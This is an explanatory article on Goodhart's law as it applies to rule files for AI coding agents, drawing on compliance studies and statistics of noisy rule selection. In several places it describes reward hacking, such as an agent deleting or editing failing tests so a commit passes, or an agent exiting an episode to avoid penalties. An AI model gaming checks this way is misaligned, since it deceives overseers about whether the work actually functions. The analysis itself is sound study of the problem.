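# Goodhart's law and written rules for AI agents: diagnosing when guidance distorts and deciding when to add more

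## Written guidance for AI agents and the four ways a proxy fails

Written guidance for AI agents consists of natural-language instructions that persist across tasks and tell an agent how to work. It includes system prompts (text that a developer places ahead of every conversation), lists of rules, and files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md that programmers keep beside their code. A rule is usually a proxy for a goal that its author cannot spell out in full. For example, "run the tests before committing" is a proxy for working software. Goodhart's law is the observation, originally from monetary economics, that proxies under pressure tend to stop tracking the goals they stand for. Later writers distinguished four ways this can happen, and anyone who maintains a file of rules can check for each.

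### Coding agents and their context files

Most research on written guidance concerns coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read, edit and test code. After a programmer describes a task, the model works in a loop, requesting files from the surrounding program, proposing edits and running tests until it stops. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that inspect, change and test a repository (a project's code and its history) and open pull requests (proposed changes) with limited human intervention.

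An AI agent starts each session without memory of the last one. A context file, which is a guidance file in the repository that the agent's software loads automatically, partly makes up for this. According to Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project*, the coding agent Claude Code starts by collecting the CLAUDE.md files from the current folder and every folder above it. It joins them from the outermost folder inwards and passes the text to the model as a user message after the system prompt. It adds files from subfolders later, when the model reads something there. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, dates Claude Code's support for AGENTS.md, the other common file name, to 18 September 2026. OpenAI's agent Codex works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it takes at most one file per folder, joins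 them from the project's root downwards so that later text overrides earlier text, and stops adding files at 32 KiB unless the user raises the limit.

The model reads a rule delivered this way as text, and nothing forces it to comply. Anthropic describes the files as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. The company advises keeping each file under 200 lines because longer files reduce adherence. For anything that must happen every time, it recommends hooks, which are commands that the program runs at fixed points whatever the model does.

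On 16 October 2026 Zarzycki checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or both at the top level of 26.3% of them. Among the 89 most-starred, the share was 59.6%. The median project with these files has 818 words of guidance. On average, 52.6% of a project's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions, and 17.6% are references such as commands and pointers. Rules on code conventions appear in 74.4% of these projects, rules on building and delivery in 72.6%, and rules on the agent's own workflow and conduct in 67.3%. These subject shares are rough, because language models classified the statements, and when Zarzycki coded 60 by hand he agreed with the models on subject areas only 43–50% of the time. He agreed 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description.

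Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, labelled an older sample of 332 files by hand and found a broadly similar pattern. Instructions on testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, on implementation details such as code style in 70.8% and on architecture in 68.1%. Security came up in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%.

The file below is invented, but its first, second and fifth rules are based on examples in Anthropic's documentation, in a repository that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues cite, and in OpenAI's documentation.

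```
# AGENTS.md

- Run `npm test` before committing. Commit only if every test passes.
- Write a test for every change.
- Keep functions under 40 lines.
- Before editing code, write a plan in PLAN.md.
- Ask before adding a production dependency.
```

None of the five rules comes with a reason, which is typical. Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives (his term for any statement with binding force, from an obligation to a permission) had no reason attached, and only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any of theirs. An agent that loads "keep functions under 40 lines" therefore gets the proxy without the goal, as does a colleague who inherits the file and has to decide whether to keep the rule.

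Files also tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 later edits to context files and gave them 139 labels, of which 78 marked added instructions and 19 marked deleted ones. Official advice also favors adding. Anthropic tells users to add to the file when the model makes the same mistake a second time, though it also tells them to review the files periodically and remove what is outdated or in conflict. When a project keeps several files, they can come to give different instructions. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of corresponding sections in coexisting files and judged that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. Researchers disagree about whether all this text helps agents.

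### Goodhart's original statement

Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, made the remark in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned web page whose first-person text reads as Goodhart's own, gives the background. In the early 1970s central banks wanted a practical way to control inflation and began to set targets for the money supply. There are several ways to measure money, and each country picked the measure that had so far shown the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could account for some of that, but not so easily for why the breakdown looked worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

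Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The web page names Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) as the best source for the line, and describes the remark as semi-jocular, based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis. Radix UK's *Big data* reports that Goodhart told an interviewer that a throwaway line in a speech had made him better known than hundreds of academic articles. He later used the law in earnest, asking in Goodhart (2006) whether it could explain the inflation record of Europe's monetary union.

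In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that the law concerns correlations that are real, not spurious, but that depend on the institutions in force when someone collected the data. For example, wedding ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children without marrying. Steele compares this with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships observed under one policy cannot predict the results of another. Lucas proposed that forecasters model how people would respond to the new policy, whereas Goodhart's one-sentence law includes no remedy.

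Most people now encounter Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version spread more widely than the original because it leaves out the statistics and the central banks.

### The four modes

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in a post titled "Goodhart Taxonomy" that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) turned the post into a paper with formulas and subtypes. Garrabrant announced the paper in MIRI's *New paper*, which illustrates all four mechanisms with height and basketball.

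The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In its formal model, a regulator (whoever steers the system) cares about G(s), the true value of each possible state s, but doesn't know enough to act on G directly, so it acts on a proxy M(s). In the simplest version, the regulator accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c, and a higher threshold c means stronger selection.

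The *regressional* mode needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Write

M = G + ε,

where ε is random noise with a normal distribution. A state with a high M probably has a high G, and probably also a lucky ε, so its true value falls short of its measured value. The shortfall grows with c. Suppose G and the noise both vary normally around zero and equally widely: a state that scores 10 then has an expected true value of 5. Selecting on M still pays, since states that score high are better on average than states that score low, but the score exaggerates by how much. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because no inexact measure escapes it. In the basketball version, height does help, yet the best player at the time stood only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. For written guidance the case looks like this: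 an author tries twenty wordings of a rule and keeps the one with the best test results, and on later tasks the gain turns out smaller because some of the winner's lead was luck.

In the *extremal* mode, selection on M pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For example, height goes with basketball ability among ordinary people, but not at the height of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Unlike in the regressional mode, where the relationship holds and the error comes from noise, harder selection here can make things worse outright.

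Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal mode in two, and the division matters for rules. Under *model insufficiency* one true relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator learned a simplified version of it from a limited range of cases. The paper writes M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is best read as the error of the simplification. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve does well until someone follows it far enough for the curvature to count. Under a *change in regime* the relationship differs from one region to another:

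G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Closer study of familiar cases can in principle cure model insufficiency, but it cannot reveal a change of regime outside those cases. Wind speed, for example, rises with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer than within it, so even perfect knowledge of the lower layer does not help with the upper. A written rule can fail in either way. "Keep functions under 40 lines" tidies ordinary code, but an agent that applies it to a long, simple table of cases scatters the table across a dozen fragments that are hard to follow.

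In both of these modes the regulator only chooses among states. The *causal* mode begins when the regulator intervenes, that is, acts on the system to move M. M and G may have gone together because G produces M, or because some third thing X produces both, and then raising M by another route leaves G where it was. Someone who wishes to be taller, notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up practice will improve at basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points at which a regulator may step in:

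- The regulator sets a *shared cause* X of both. Afterwards only the leftover errors connect M with G. If a teacher drills general test-taking skill, the scores on two different tests will probably correlate less than they did, since a common reason for doing well on both has changed. The outcome need not be worse than before, but M has become a poorer guide for any further step.
- The regulator sets an *intermediary*, a link in the chain that leads from G to M. M can then rise without any change in G.
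- The regulator sets M directly, which the paper calls *metric manipulation*. A teacher who alters the grades has changed M and taught nobody anything.

A regulator can fall into this mode even if they perfectly understood the system as it was before they intervened. In the paper's example, building enough windmills in one place slows the wind that the wind-speed model predicted. Steele's restriction on ring sales also fits this mode, on a natural reading, as metric manipulation, and so does the fourth rule in the sample file. Careful developers wrote plans before editing and produced good code, so the author required a plan, and the agent now writes one but codes exactly as it did before.

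The *adversarial* mode requires a second actor with aims of its own. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these cases by whether the regulator has given the other agent an incentive. If it has not, the agent acts first, knowing which metric the regulator will use. The paper's model of this case is named after Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's about the corruption of social indicators. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is slack unrelated to it, and the agent selects on M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is its own goal. So the agent favours states in which G_A and X are both high. When the regulator later picks states with a high M_R, many of them score well because of X, and the agent has already arranged those states to its own advantage.

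When the regulator offers an incentive, the agent's goal becomes its original goal plus the metric, M_R. The paper calls the results cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the normal cobra effect, the agent changes a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed was constant, such as cobra breeding. In the non-causal variant, the agent only selects hard on the metric, which produces the regressional or extremal failure that the regulator's own selection might have caused.

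The first rule in the sample file, to commit only if every test passes, illustrates the adversarial case. A coding agent trained to finish tasks deletes the failing test and commits. Some rule writers evidently expect this, since Zarzycki found that 4.9% of files with rules on how to write tests forbid weakening tests to make them pass.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The most searching criticism comes from the post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, whose author doubts that the regressional mode is a case of Goodhart's law. Suppose average ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest players, and none of the other three modes is at work. Choosing by height will then miss the best player, but height is no worse a measure than it was before anyone used it. Goodhart's wording and Strathern's both describe a change, the collapse of a regularity or the worsening of a measure,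 and neither happens here. The author would keep the term for losses beyond the error that any imperfect correlation brings, but grants that a correlation usually weakens when one looks only at the top of the range, and that people may underestimate how far even highly correlated variables diverge there.

The objection is right historically. Steele's account concerns real regularities that fail because people respond to a new policy, which excludes plain noise. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that nobody had laid out the original terms formally and that their categories do not match what was first discussed. The history matters less to someone who maintains rules. An author who measures a six-point improvement from a new rule and expects to keep all six points has made a mistake, and the regressional mode is an adequate name for it.

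The same post says "adversarial" is too broad compared with the other categories and tries to split it. An incentive can give the highest reward to the wrong outcome. It can also give the highest reward to the right outcome but reward the steps toward it badly. For example, an agent learning to cross a room met many penalties and few rewards, so it learned to walk out of bounds because that ended the episode without a penalty. Or the agent can falsify the report of its results, as executives did when they inflated earnings to collect bonuses. A reply beneath the post, apparently by Manheim, accepts that the adversarial mode was always less clear than the others. It points to a later paper on multi-agent systems, which claims that every multi-agent failure is one of the single-agent modes, caused by misaligned goals or a failure to coordinate.

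If that is correct, "adversarial" describes who broke the link between proxy and goal, while the other three labels describe how it broke. A single failure can then be both adversarial and extremal, and whoever diagnoses it has to determine both who broke the link and how.

This bears on the remaining complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, that three of the modes have statistical or causal definitions while one refers to agents. Without a shared vocabulary, it is hard to prove that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. The post more or less accepts this because no single formalism seems to capture the phenomenon. Manheim and Garrabrant never claimed that the categories were separate or complete. They write that the forms often occur together, and Garrabrant counted "at least" four. The taxonomy works better as a list of things to look for than as a way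 to assign each failure to exactly one category.

### From metrics to instructions

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote about metrics throughout, and their M assigns a number to every state. A rule is a sentence with no number attached, so applying their definitions to rules requires an argument that extends the paper.

The definition of a Goodhart effect applies to written rules roughly as follows. A rule divides the possible ways of doing a task into those that comply and those that do not. The proxy M(s) is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so demanding compliance means setting c = 1. The author chose the rule because compliance and good work went together in the cases the author knew, which is the observed regularity. Pressure towards compliance then comes from the author, the agent, a training process or somebody else. Together, the proxy, the regularity and the pressure satisfy the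 definition.

Any of these can be missing. A description, such as a line about where a project keeps its API code, can be wrong or out of date, but it does not stand in for a goal. By Zarzycki's count, close to half of the statements in context files are descriptions and references. Some rules require almost exactly what the author wants. "Ask before adding a production dependency" comes close if the author wants a say in the decision. The pressure may also be absent, since the model only reads the rule. If an agent ignores an instruction, it has failed the author, but Goodhart's law does not explain the failure.

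The fit also varies by mode. Compliance with a single rule has only two values and therefore no upper tail, so the regressional mode seldom applies to it. That mode applies instead to the score, such as the share of tests passed, that an author uses to compare versions of the guidance. There M is an ordinary number, and the paper applies as written. In the extremal mode, a two-valued M has no extreme values, but the idea of a region where the old relationship fails carries over well enough. An agent reaches such a region when it applies a rule to kinds of work that the author never saw, or more literally than any colleague would.

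The causal mode arguably suits rules better than it suits many metrics. The instruction "before editing code, write a plan" causes the agent to write a plan, which is an intervention in the paper's sense, rather than selecting work that already includes one. The adversarial mode is harder to apply because it assumes an agent with its own goal, and people disagree about whether language models have goals. However, the formal model requires only something that selects for the proxy together with some other quantity. A training process that rewards finished tasks can do that whether or not the model has goals.

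## Naming the goal, the proxy and the optimiser behind a rule

A rule such as "Run all tests before finishing" can distort behaviour only when somebody or something chooses between alternatives by whether they comply with it, or by a score that the author takes as a sign that the rule works. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. The wording of a rule doesn't show how much that is, so whoever maintains the file also has to know who or what is selecting, and for what.

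### Five optimisers and their proxies

A single file of rules can involve several selection processes at once, each with its own proxy. The table below extends Manheim and Garrabrant's two roles, regulator and agent, to the parties that usually deal with such a file. Assigning the roles this way is an interpretation of their model, which they did not develop for written instructions.

| Optimiser | Chooses among | Selects for (proxy) | What the author wants (goal) |
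|---|---|---|---|
| An author who keeps the rules that raise a score | Versions of the guidance | Score on some trial tasks | Better work on future tasks |
| The agent | Actions within one task | Agreement with the text of the rule | Work that serves the rule's purpose |
| A training process that rewards instruction following | Versions of the model | A grader's verdict that an answer followed its instructions | A model that does what people mean |
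| An automatic prompt tuner | Many machine-written versions of the guidance | Score on some trial tasks | Better work on future tasks |
| An outsider who exploits the agent's obedience | Texts to leave where the agent will read them | Whether the agent takes the text for an instruction | Obedience only to people entitled to give instructions |

The author and the tuner both select among wordings, but with different strength. An author who compares three wordings and keeps the best selects weakly, while a tuning program that scores five hundred selects strongly. The author may also notice that the winning version is absurd, which the tuner can't do because it uses only the score.

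It is less obvious whether the agent selects anything, since a model may write a compliant answer without weighing alternatives. But a coding agent tries an edit, runs a check and tries again, and this loop discards whatever fails the check even if no single step involves a choice.

A model is trained before anyone writes rules for it, so a rule's author inherits the results of that training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A reward model, which is trained to score answers in place of human raters, may then learn to reward length, and training against it produces longer answers that are no better. An author who then writes "keep summaries short" is working against what the model learned in training.

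But a model trained to follow instructions won't necessarily use every available means to satisfy them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) distinguishes the gap between what developers intend and the objective they write down from the gap between that objective and what the trained model learns to do. The second gap exists because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops short of the optimum. The text of a rule is therefore one of several influences on the agent, and its strength needs to be measured.

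### Four things to write down

For each rule that matters, the maintainer can write down the goal, what the rule makes observable, who selects, and how hard. The goal should make sense without mentioning the rule. If the only goal anyone can name for "run all tests before finishing" is that the agent runs the tests, then either running them is the goal or everyone has forgotten why the rule is there. A filled-in entry might look like this:

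```
Rule:        Run all tests before finishing.
Goal:        The change works and breaks nothing that worked before.
Observable:  A test command in the session log, and its result.
Who selects: The agent, and a reviewer who sends back untested work.
How hard:    Weakly. One run per task, and a failed test blocks nothing.
```

The proxy for the third line depends on what the reviewer reads. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* that "run the linter" (a program that checks code for style and simple errors) is a clear instruction that leaves no trace in the files. The same is true of running tests. A reviewer who reads only the finished change has to take the agent's word for it, so the proxy is a sentence in the agent's closing message. The log is a better proxy because it shows the command and its result.

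Suppose the agent runs the tests, sees three fail, reports this and finishes. It has complied and the author is unhappy, but the relationship between proxy and goal hasn't collapsed, because the rule never required a pass. So the author changes the rule to "finish only when all tests pass" and enforces it with a hook. The agent now edits and reruns until the suite passes, perhaps thirty times, and keeps only an attempt that passes. The author changed just a few words in the file, but the observable has moved from running the tests to passing them, and the pressure has gone from weak to strong.

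*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. In ordinary work, "the suite passes" and "the software works" may differ only slightly. But making thirty attempts and keeping only those that pass is a fairly thorough search for cases where the suite passes and the software doesn't work. The agent can usually edit the tests, which is one way to produce such a case.

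The last line, on how hard the selection is, can rarely be filled in with a single number. It helps to count the competing alternatives and note what happens to the losers. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. They are writing about training general-purpose AI, where they think passing that point could be irreversible. Someone maintaining rules has a much easier task because they can delete the rule and run the task again.

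### Failures that are not Goodhart effects

Many rules fail even though no proxy has diverged from its goal, and these failures need different remedies. In the simplest case, the agent ignored the rule, so the log is worth checking before theorising about distortion. An ignored rule can still mislead its author. If the trial score happens to rise in the week the author adds the rule, the author credits the rule with the gain and keeps it. This is a Goodhart effect in the first row of the table, even though the agent never complied.

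A stale or false line does harm even without optimisation. If a file places the API code in a folder that the team has since renamed, an agent that reads the line once will look in the wrong place. Stale guidance can be hard to tell apart from the effects of optimisation in practice, because a project may change while an agent is optimising for a rule, much as the oil shock coincided with monetary targeting. If the line would mislead a new colleague who read it once today, it needs correcting, even if optimisation is also causing problems.

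Contradictions are fairly common in real files. Dawarich's files, for example, specify two formatting tools. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of rule following by coding agents, tested such conflicts in April 2026 on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. It used four pairs of incompatible style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and swapped their places in about half of the 916 runs. Rules in the system prompt, in a project file such as AGENTS.md and in the user's request ranked equally. They took precedence over rules in tool descriptions, which took precedence over rules in the descriptions of reusable skills. This order is only a tendency, since just six of the nine models individually showed it exactly. Still, an agent can break a rule because of where the rule is placed, and an author who sees only the outcome may blame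 the wording.

Finally, the agent may lack the skill to follow the rule. An agent told to avoid race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of parallel operations) may try and fail, just as it would have without the rule. More text rarely helps unless it supplies the missing knowledge. This case can turn into a Goodhart effect, because an agent that cannot do what the author wants may still be able to satisfy the rule's wording.

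### How far agents comply

The main study in *Harness-IF* used a library of 642 rules. The researchers started the library from public project documents and expanded it partly with model-written proposals. They built 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules in force, and had 12 models attempt every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on individual rules. Compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, with GPT-5.5 at 83.1%.

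A pass may be a coincidence, since the agent might have done the same thing without the rule. To check for this, Huang and colleagues reran tasks on nine models with the rule withheld, and labelled the rule by how it related to the default behaviour when at least five of the nine agreed. On rules that went against the default, all 12 models did worse, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (5.8 on average). The labels are imperfect because only 44.1% of the verdicts in that group come from the withholding experiment, and most of the others come from earlier curation.

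The distinction also matters for Goodhart's law, because a rule can distort an agent's work through compliance only if the agent follows it and would not have complied anyway. Models followed rules that required them to depart from their defaults 66.1% to 78.6% of the time, often enough for a badly chosen rule to do damage.

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the wording of one rule while keeping its demand the same. They added the rule to the end of the context file in 86 tasks from 10 repositories. It required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. One version was a plain order, another gave a reason (an audit system uses the marker to find functions an agent has touched), a third began with "if", and a fourth was a prohibition. Each agent attempted each task three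 times per version, and a session counted as compliant only if every function carried the comment.

| Agent software and model | Plain order | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

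The conditional version did worse than the plain order and the reasoned version in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. Giving the reason made no difference to Opus 5, lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. So giving the agent the goal along with the proxy does not reliably increase compliance. The experiment could not show whether it makes the agent comply more sensibly, because it only checked whether a marker comment was present. It also tested only one sentence per style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentence rather than the style.

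The table also shows that the second row of the optimiser table depends heavily on the agent. The same order in the same file shaped most sessions with Opus 5 and almost none with Qwen3-Coder-Next. If contributors to a project use different agents, the project effectively has a different set of working rules for each agent.

Both of these studies gave agents rules under controlled conditions. Voria and colleagues instead studied past work by agents in 268 public repositories. They matched 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex to the version of the context file in force at the time. Language models extracted the instructions and wrote a small checking script for each one that left a trace in the files. Of 14,902 candidate instructions, 2,053 had both an accepted script and at least one commit to check.

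On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Small samples exaggerate this split, since the median instruction applied to only three commits and a quarter applied to just one. Still, among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents followed 86.2% either always or never. An average compliance rate is therefore nearly useless to a maintainer. Agents probably follow the rule under suspicion either always or never, and checking a handful of sessions will often show which.

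### Why measured compliance is a proxy

The maintainer wants to know whether the agent did what the rule was meant to bring about, and did it because of the rule, but the studies record the verdict of a judge or a script. In *Harness-IF*, a language model, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 verdicts that could be compared, and the changes in individual models' pass rates ranged from a 40-point drop to a 33-point rise. The finding that models follow rules less well when the rules go against their defaults held up in the subset that programs checked without a judge. The pass rates themselves, such as 85.9%, depend on the method of measurement as much as on the agents.

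Voria and colleagues' scripts can both understate and overstate agents' compliance. The researchers inspected 94 scripts by hand and found that 67 implemented their instruction correctly. A common fault was treating an example from the file as a literal requirement, which understates compliance. In addition, 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant. A filter removed most of these cases, but any that remained overstate compliance. The researchers also did not observe what the agents would have done without the instructions, so some of the compliance would probably have happened anyway.

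An imperfect measure does little harm until someone selects on it. An author who rewords a rule until its compliance score rises is the optimiser in the first row of the table, and compliance is the proxy. Voria and colleagues advise developers to prefer instructions that can be checked in the files an agent changes. That makes sense for auditing, but anyone who prunes a file this way is selecting rules for visibility. Instructions on building and running software made up 8.8% of the clear, actionable instructions in their sample but only 2.9% of those that also left a trace. "Run all tests before finishing" would be among the first rules cut. It seems better to keep such a rule and make it leave a trace, for instance by having the project's server run the tests on every change.

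### When the label is earned

One can describe any failed instruction afterwards as a proxy that diverged from its goal. If the label fits every bad rule, it doesn't distinguish between them, and "this is Goodhart's law" only means that the rule didn't work. Manheim and Garrabrant note that people have stretched the law, perhaps so far that its meaning is ambiguous.

Research on reward hacking, where training earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, faced the same difficulty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) resolves it by comparing everything with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before the optimisation starts. Write P for the proxy reward and G for the true reward, with means P̄ and Ḡ and standard deviations σ_P and σ_G under the base policy. P counts as a proxy only if

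r = E[(P − P̄)(G − Ḡ)] / (σ_P σ_G) > 0,

where E is the average over what the base policy does. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for P earns less true reward than the base policy did. A simulated driver that scores well on P but drives worse than a typical human is an example. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the definition and describes the remedy that goes with it, which is to hold the trained policy close to the base policy when the correlation is weak.

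For a written rule, the natural base policy is the agent working without it. The maintainer can run a task twenty times without the rule, sort the runs by whether the agent did the required thing anyway, and check whether those that did came out better. If they didn't, the rule probably had no working proxy and was simply a bad idea. This check doesn't work if the agent never does the thing unprompted, as one would expect with "# @tracked", because there are no such runs to compare. The maintainer then has to use other evidence, such as how the work of careful colleagues turned out.

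The second half of the definition is too strict here because it excludes two cases that Manheim and Garrabrant count as Goodhart effects. An agent that writes an empty plan and then codes as it always did is no worse than its base policy, and a wording that beat the others partly by luck still helps, though less than expected. A weaker condition, which covers both cases, is that the proxy tracked the goal before anyone selected for it, and that the selection itself made the work serve the goal less well than we would expect from that earlier relationship.

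Evidence can show that a case doesn't meet this condition, which keeps the term meaningful. A rule that was wrong from the start doesn't meet the first half, and a line that went out of date without any pressure on it doesn't meet the second. The condition also predicts that if pressure caused the trouble, easing it should make the proxy informative again. For example, once the author stops requiring plans, the plans that still appear should again be a fair sign of careful work. Easing enforcement would not correct a wrong folder name.

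## Checking whether a rule's measured benefit is noise: the regressional mode

A coding agent given the same task twice may solve it once and fail it once, so a rule's measured results partly reflect luck. This is how the regressional mode enters written guidance. Authors select for luck when they write a rule after one failure and see the next attempt succeed, or when they compare several rules on trial tasks and keep the best.

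### How much an agent varies from run to run

*AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs, with an identical setup, of an agent built on the model GLM-5.1 over 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others.

Setting a model's temperature to zero, which should make it always pick its most probable next word, doesn't remove the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two set-ups at temperature zero that differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt. Their first attempts should therefore have had the same results, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set-up and failed in the other.

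For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues in which automated tests judge the agent's fix. They ran each configuration ten times, and each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Each word a model generates depends on everything before it, so a tiny early difference can grow. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments) and then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and solved the task. The three models in this experiment are weaker than current ones, but the stronger models' results vary too, as the Claude Opus 4.6 results below show.

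### Rules written after one failure

Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time, at random. The author sees a failure, adds a rule, runs the task again and sees it pass. With a useless rule, the task would still pass 70% of the time. If the author initially thought the rule had a 50% chance of eliminating the failure, one pass should raise that only to 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%. It takes nine passes in a row before the chance of seeing such a streak with a useless rule falls below 5% (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). If the agent fails 10% of the time, it takes 29 passes.

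The comparison is also biased because authors test a rule just after the agent has failed. The "before" run is therefore always a bad one, and the next run will tend to be better whatever rule they write.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 77.78% said they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. In the project histories it examined, however, the most common changes were adding context (29.17%) and enriching existing rules (26.59%). The study also assessed 160 rule changes and found that compliance with the rule rose from 49.14% to 72.13% after the change. Some of that rise may be real, but if developers edit a rule when compliance happens to be low, compliance will recover somewhat after any edit.

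In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) tested past fixes directly. In Aliabadi's personal repository, any agent mistake that could plausibly recur had to become a written rule or an automatic check, and the main rule file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. For each of five old failures, Aliabadi restored the repository to its state just before the fix and ran the original task on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without it.

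The agent declined one task. In another, it had to update the skill counts in the documentation. It failed in all three runs without the automatic check, but did not fail in the two runs it completed with the check. In the remaining three tasks, the old failure never appeared, with or without the fix. Only one of those three tested a written rule, which told the agent to read the newest log entry before quoting a past decision. The other two tested an automatic check and a hook, and the agent never did anything that would have triggered either.

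Aliabadi suggests that newer models no longer make these mistakes, and adds that the replay may have missed some trigger in the original session. The original incidents also involved other models. The failures may also have always been rare. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs will be absent from three runs in a row 34% of the time, so these replays cannot distinguish a failure that no longer happens from one that happens occasionally. All 30 sessions together took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so ten or twenty repeats are affordable for many rules.

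Noise of this kind also makes files longer. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) models prompt maintenance and assumes that an agent sometimes fails a requirement even when an instruction already covers it. The maintainer responds to the failure by adding another instruction. In one of the paper's simulations, the maintainer was a language model that had asked for two blank lines between paragraphs. The only feedback it received was that the response had the wrong number of paragraphs, and it changed the instruction to ask for three blank lines.

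### Choosing the best scorer

The second way of selecting luck is easier to put into numbers. Let T be a rule's true effect on the pass rate, in percentage points, and D its measured effect:

D = T + e,

where e is the error that comes from running a limited number of tasks a limited number of times. Suppose that true effects vary normally around zero from one rule to the next, and that the error is also normal and independent of T. The best estimate of T from D is then a straight line through zero with slope Cov(T, D)/Var(D). Because T and e are independent, Cov(T, D) = Cov(T, T + e) = Var(T), while Var(D) = Var(T) + Var(e). Therefore

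expected true gain = measured gain × Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between rules.

Now take 58 tasks that the agent passes about half the time, and run each once with the rule and once without. The standard error of one pass rate is √(0.25/58), or 6.6 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error √2 times as large, about 9.3 points. Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, so that most rules change the pass rate by less than that. A measured gain of 13.8 points then implies an expected true gain of

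13.8 × 9 / (9 + 86.2) ≈ 1.3 points.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of true effects. If their standard deviation were 10 points, the same measurement would imply a gain of 7.4 points. An author who expects large effects needs a reason other than the score.

Testing more candidates widens the gap between measured and true gains. The table uses the same assumptions, and each candidate has its own no-rule run.

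| Candidates tested | Average measured gain of the winner | Average true gain of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 points | 0.8 points |
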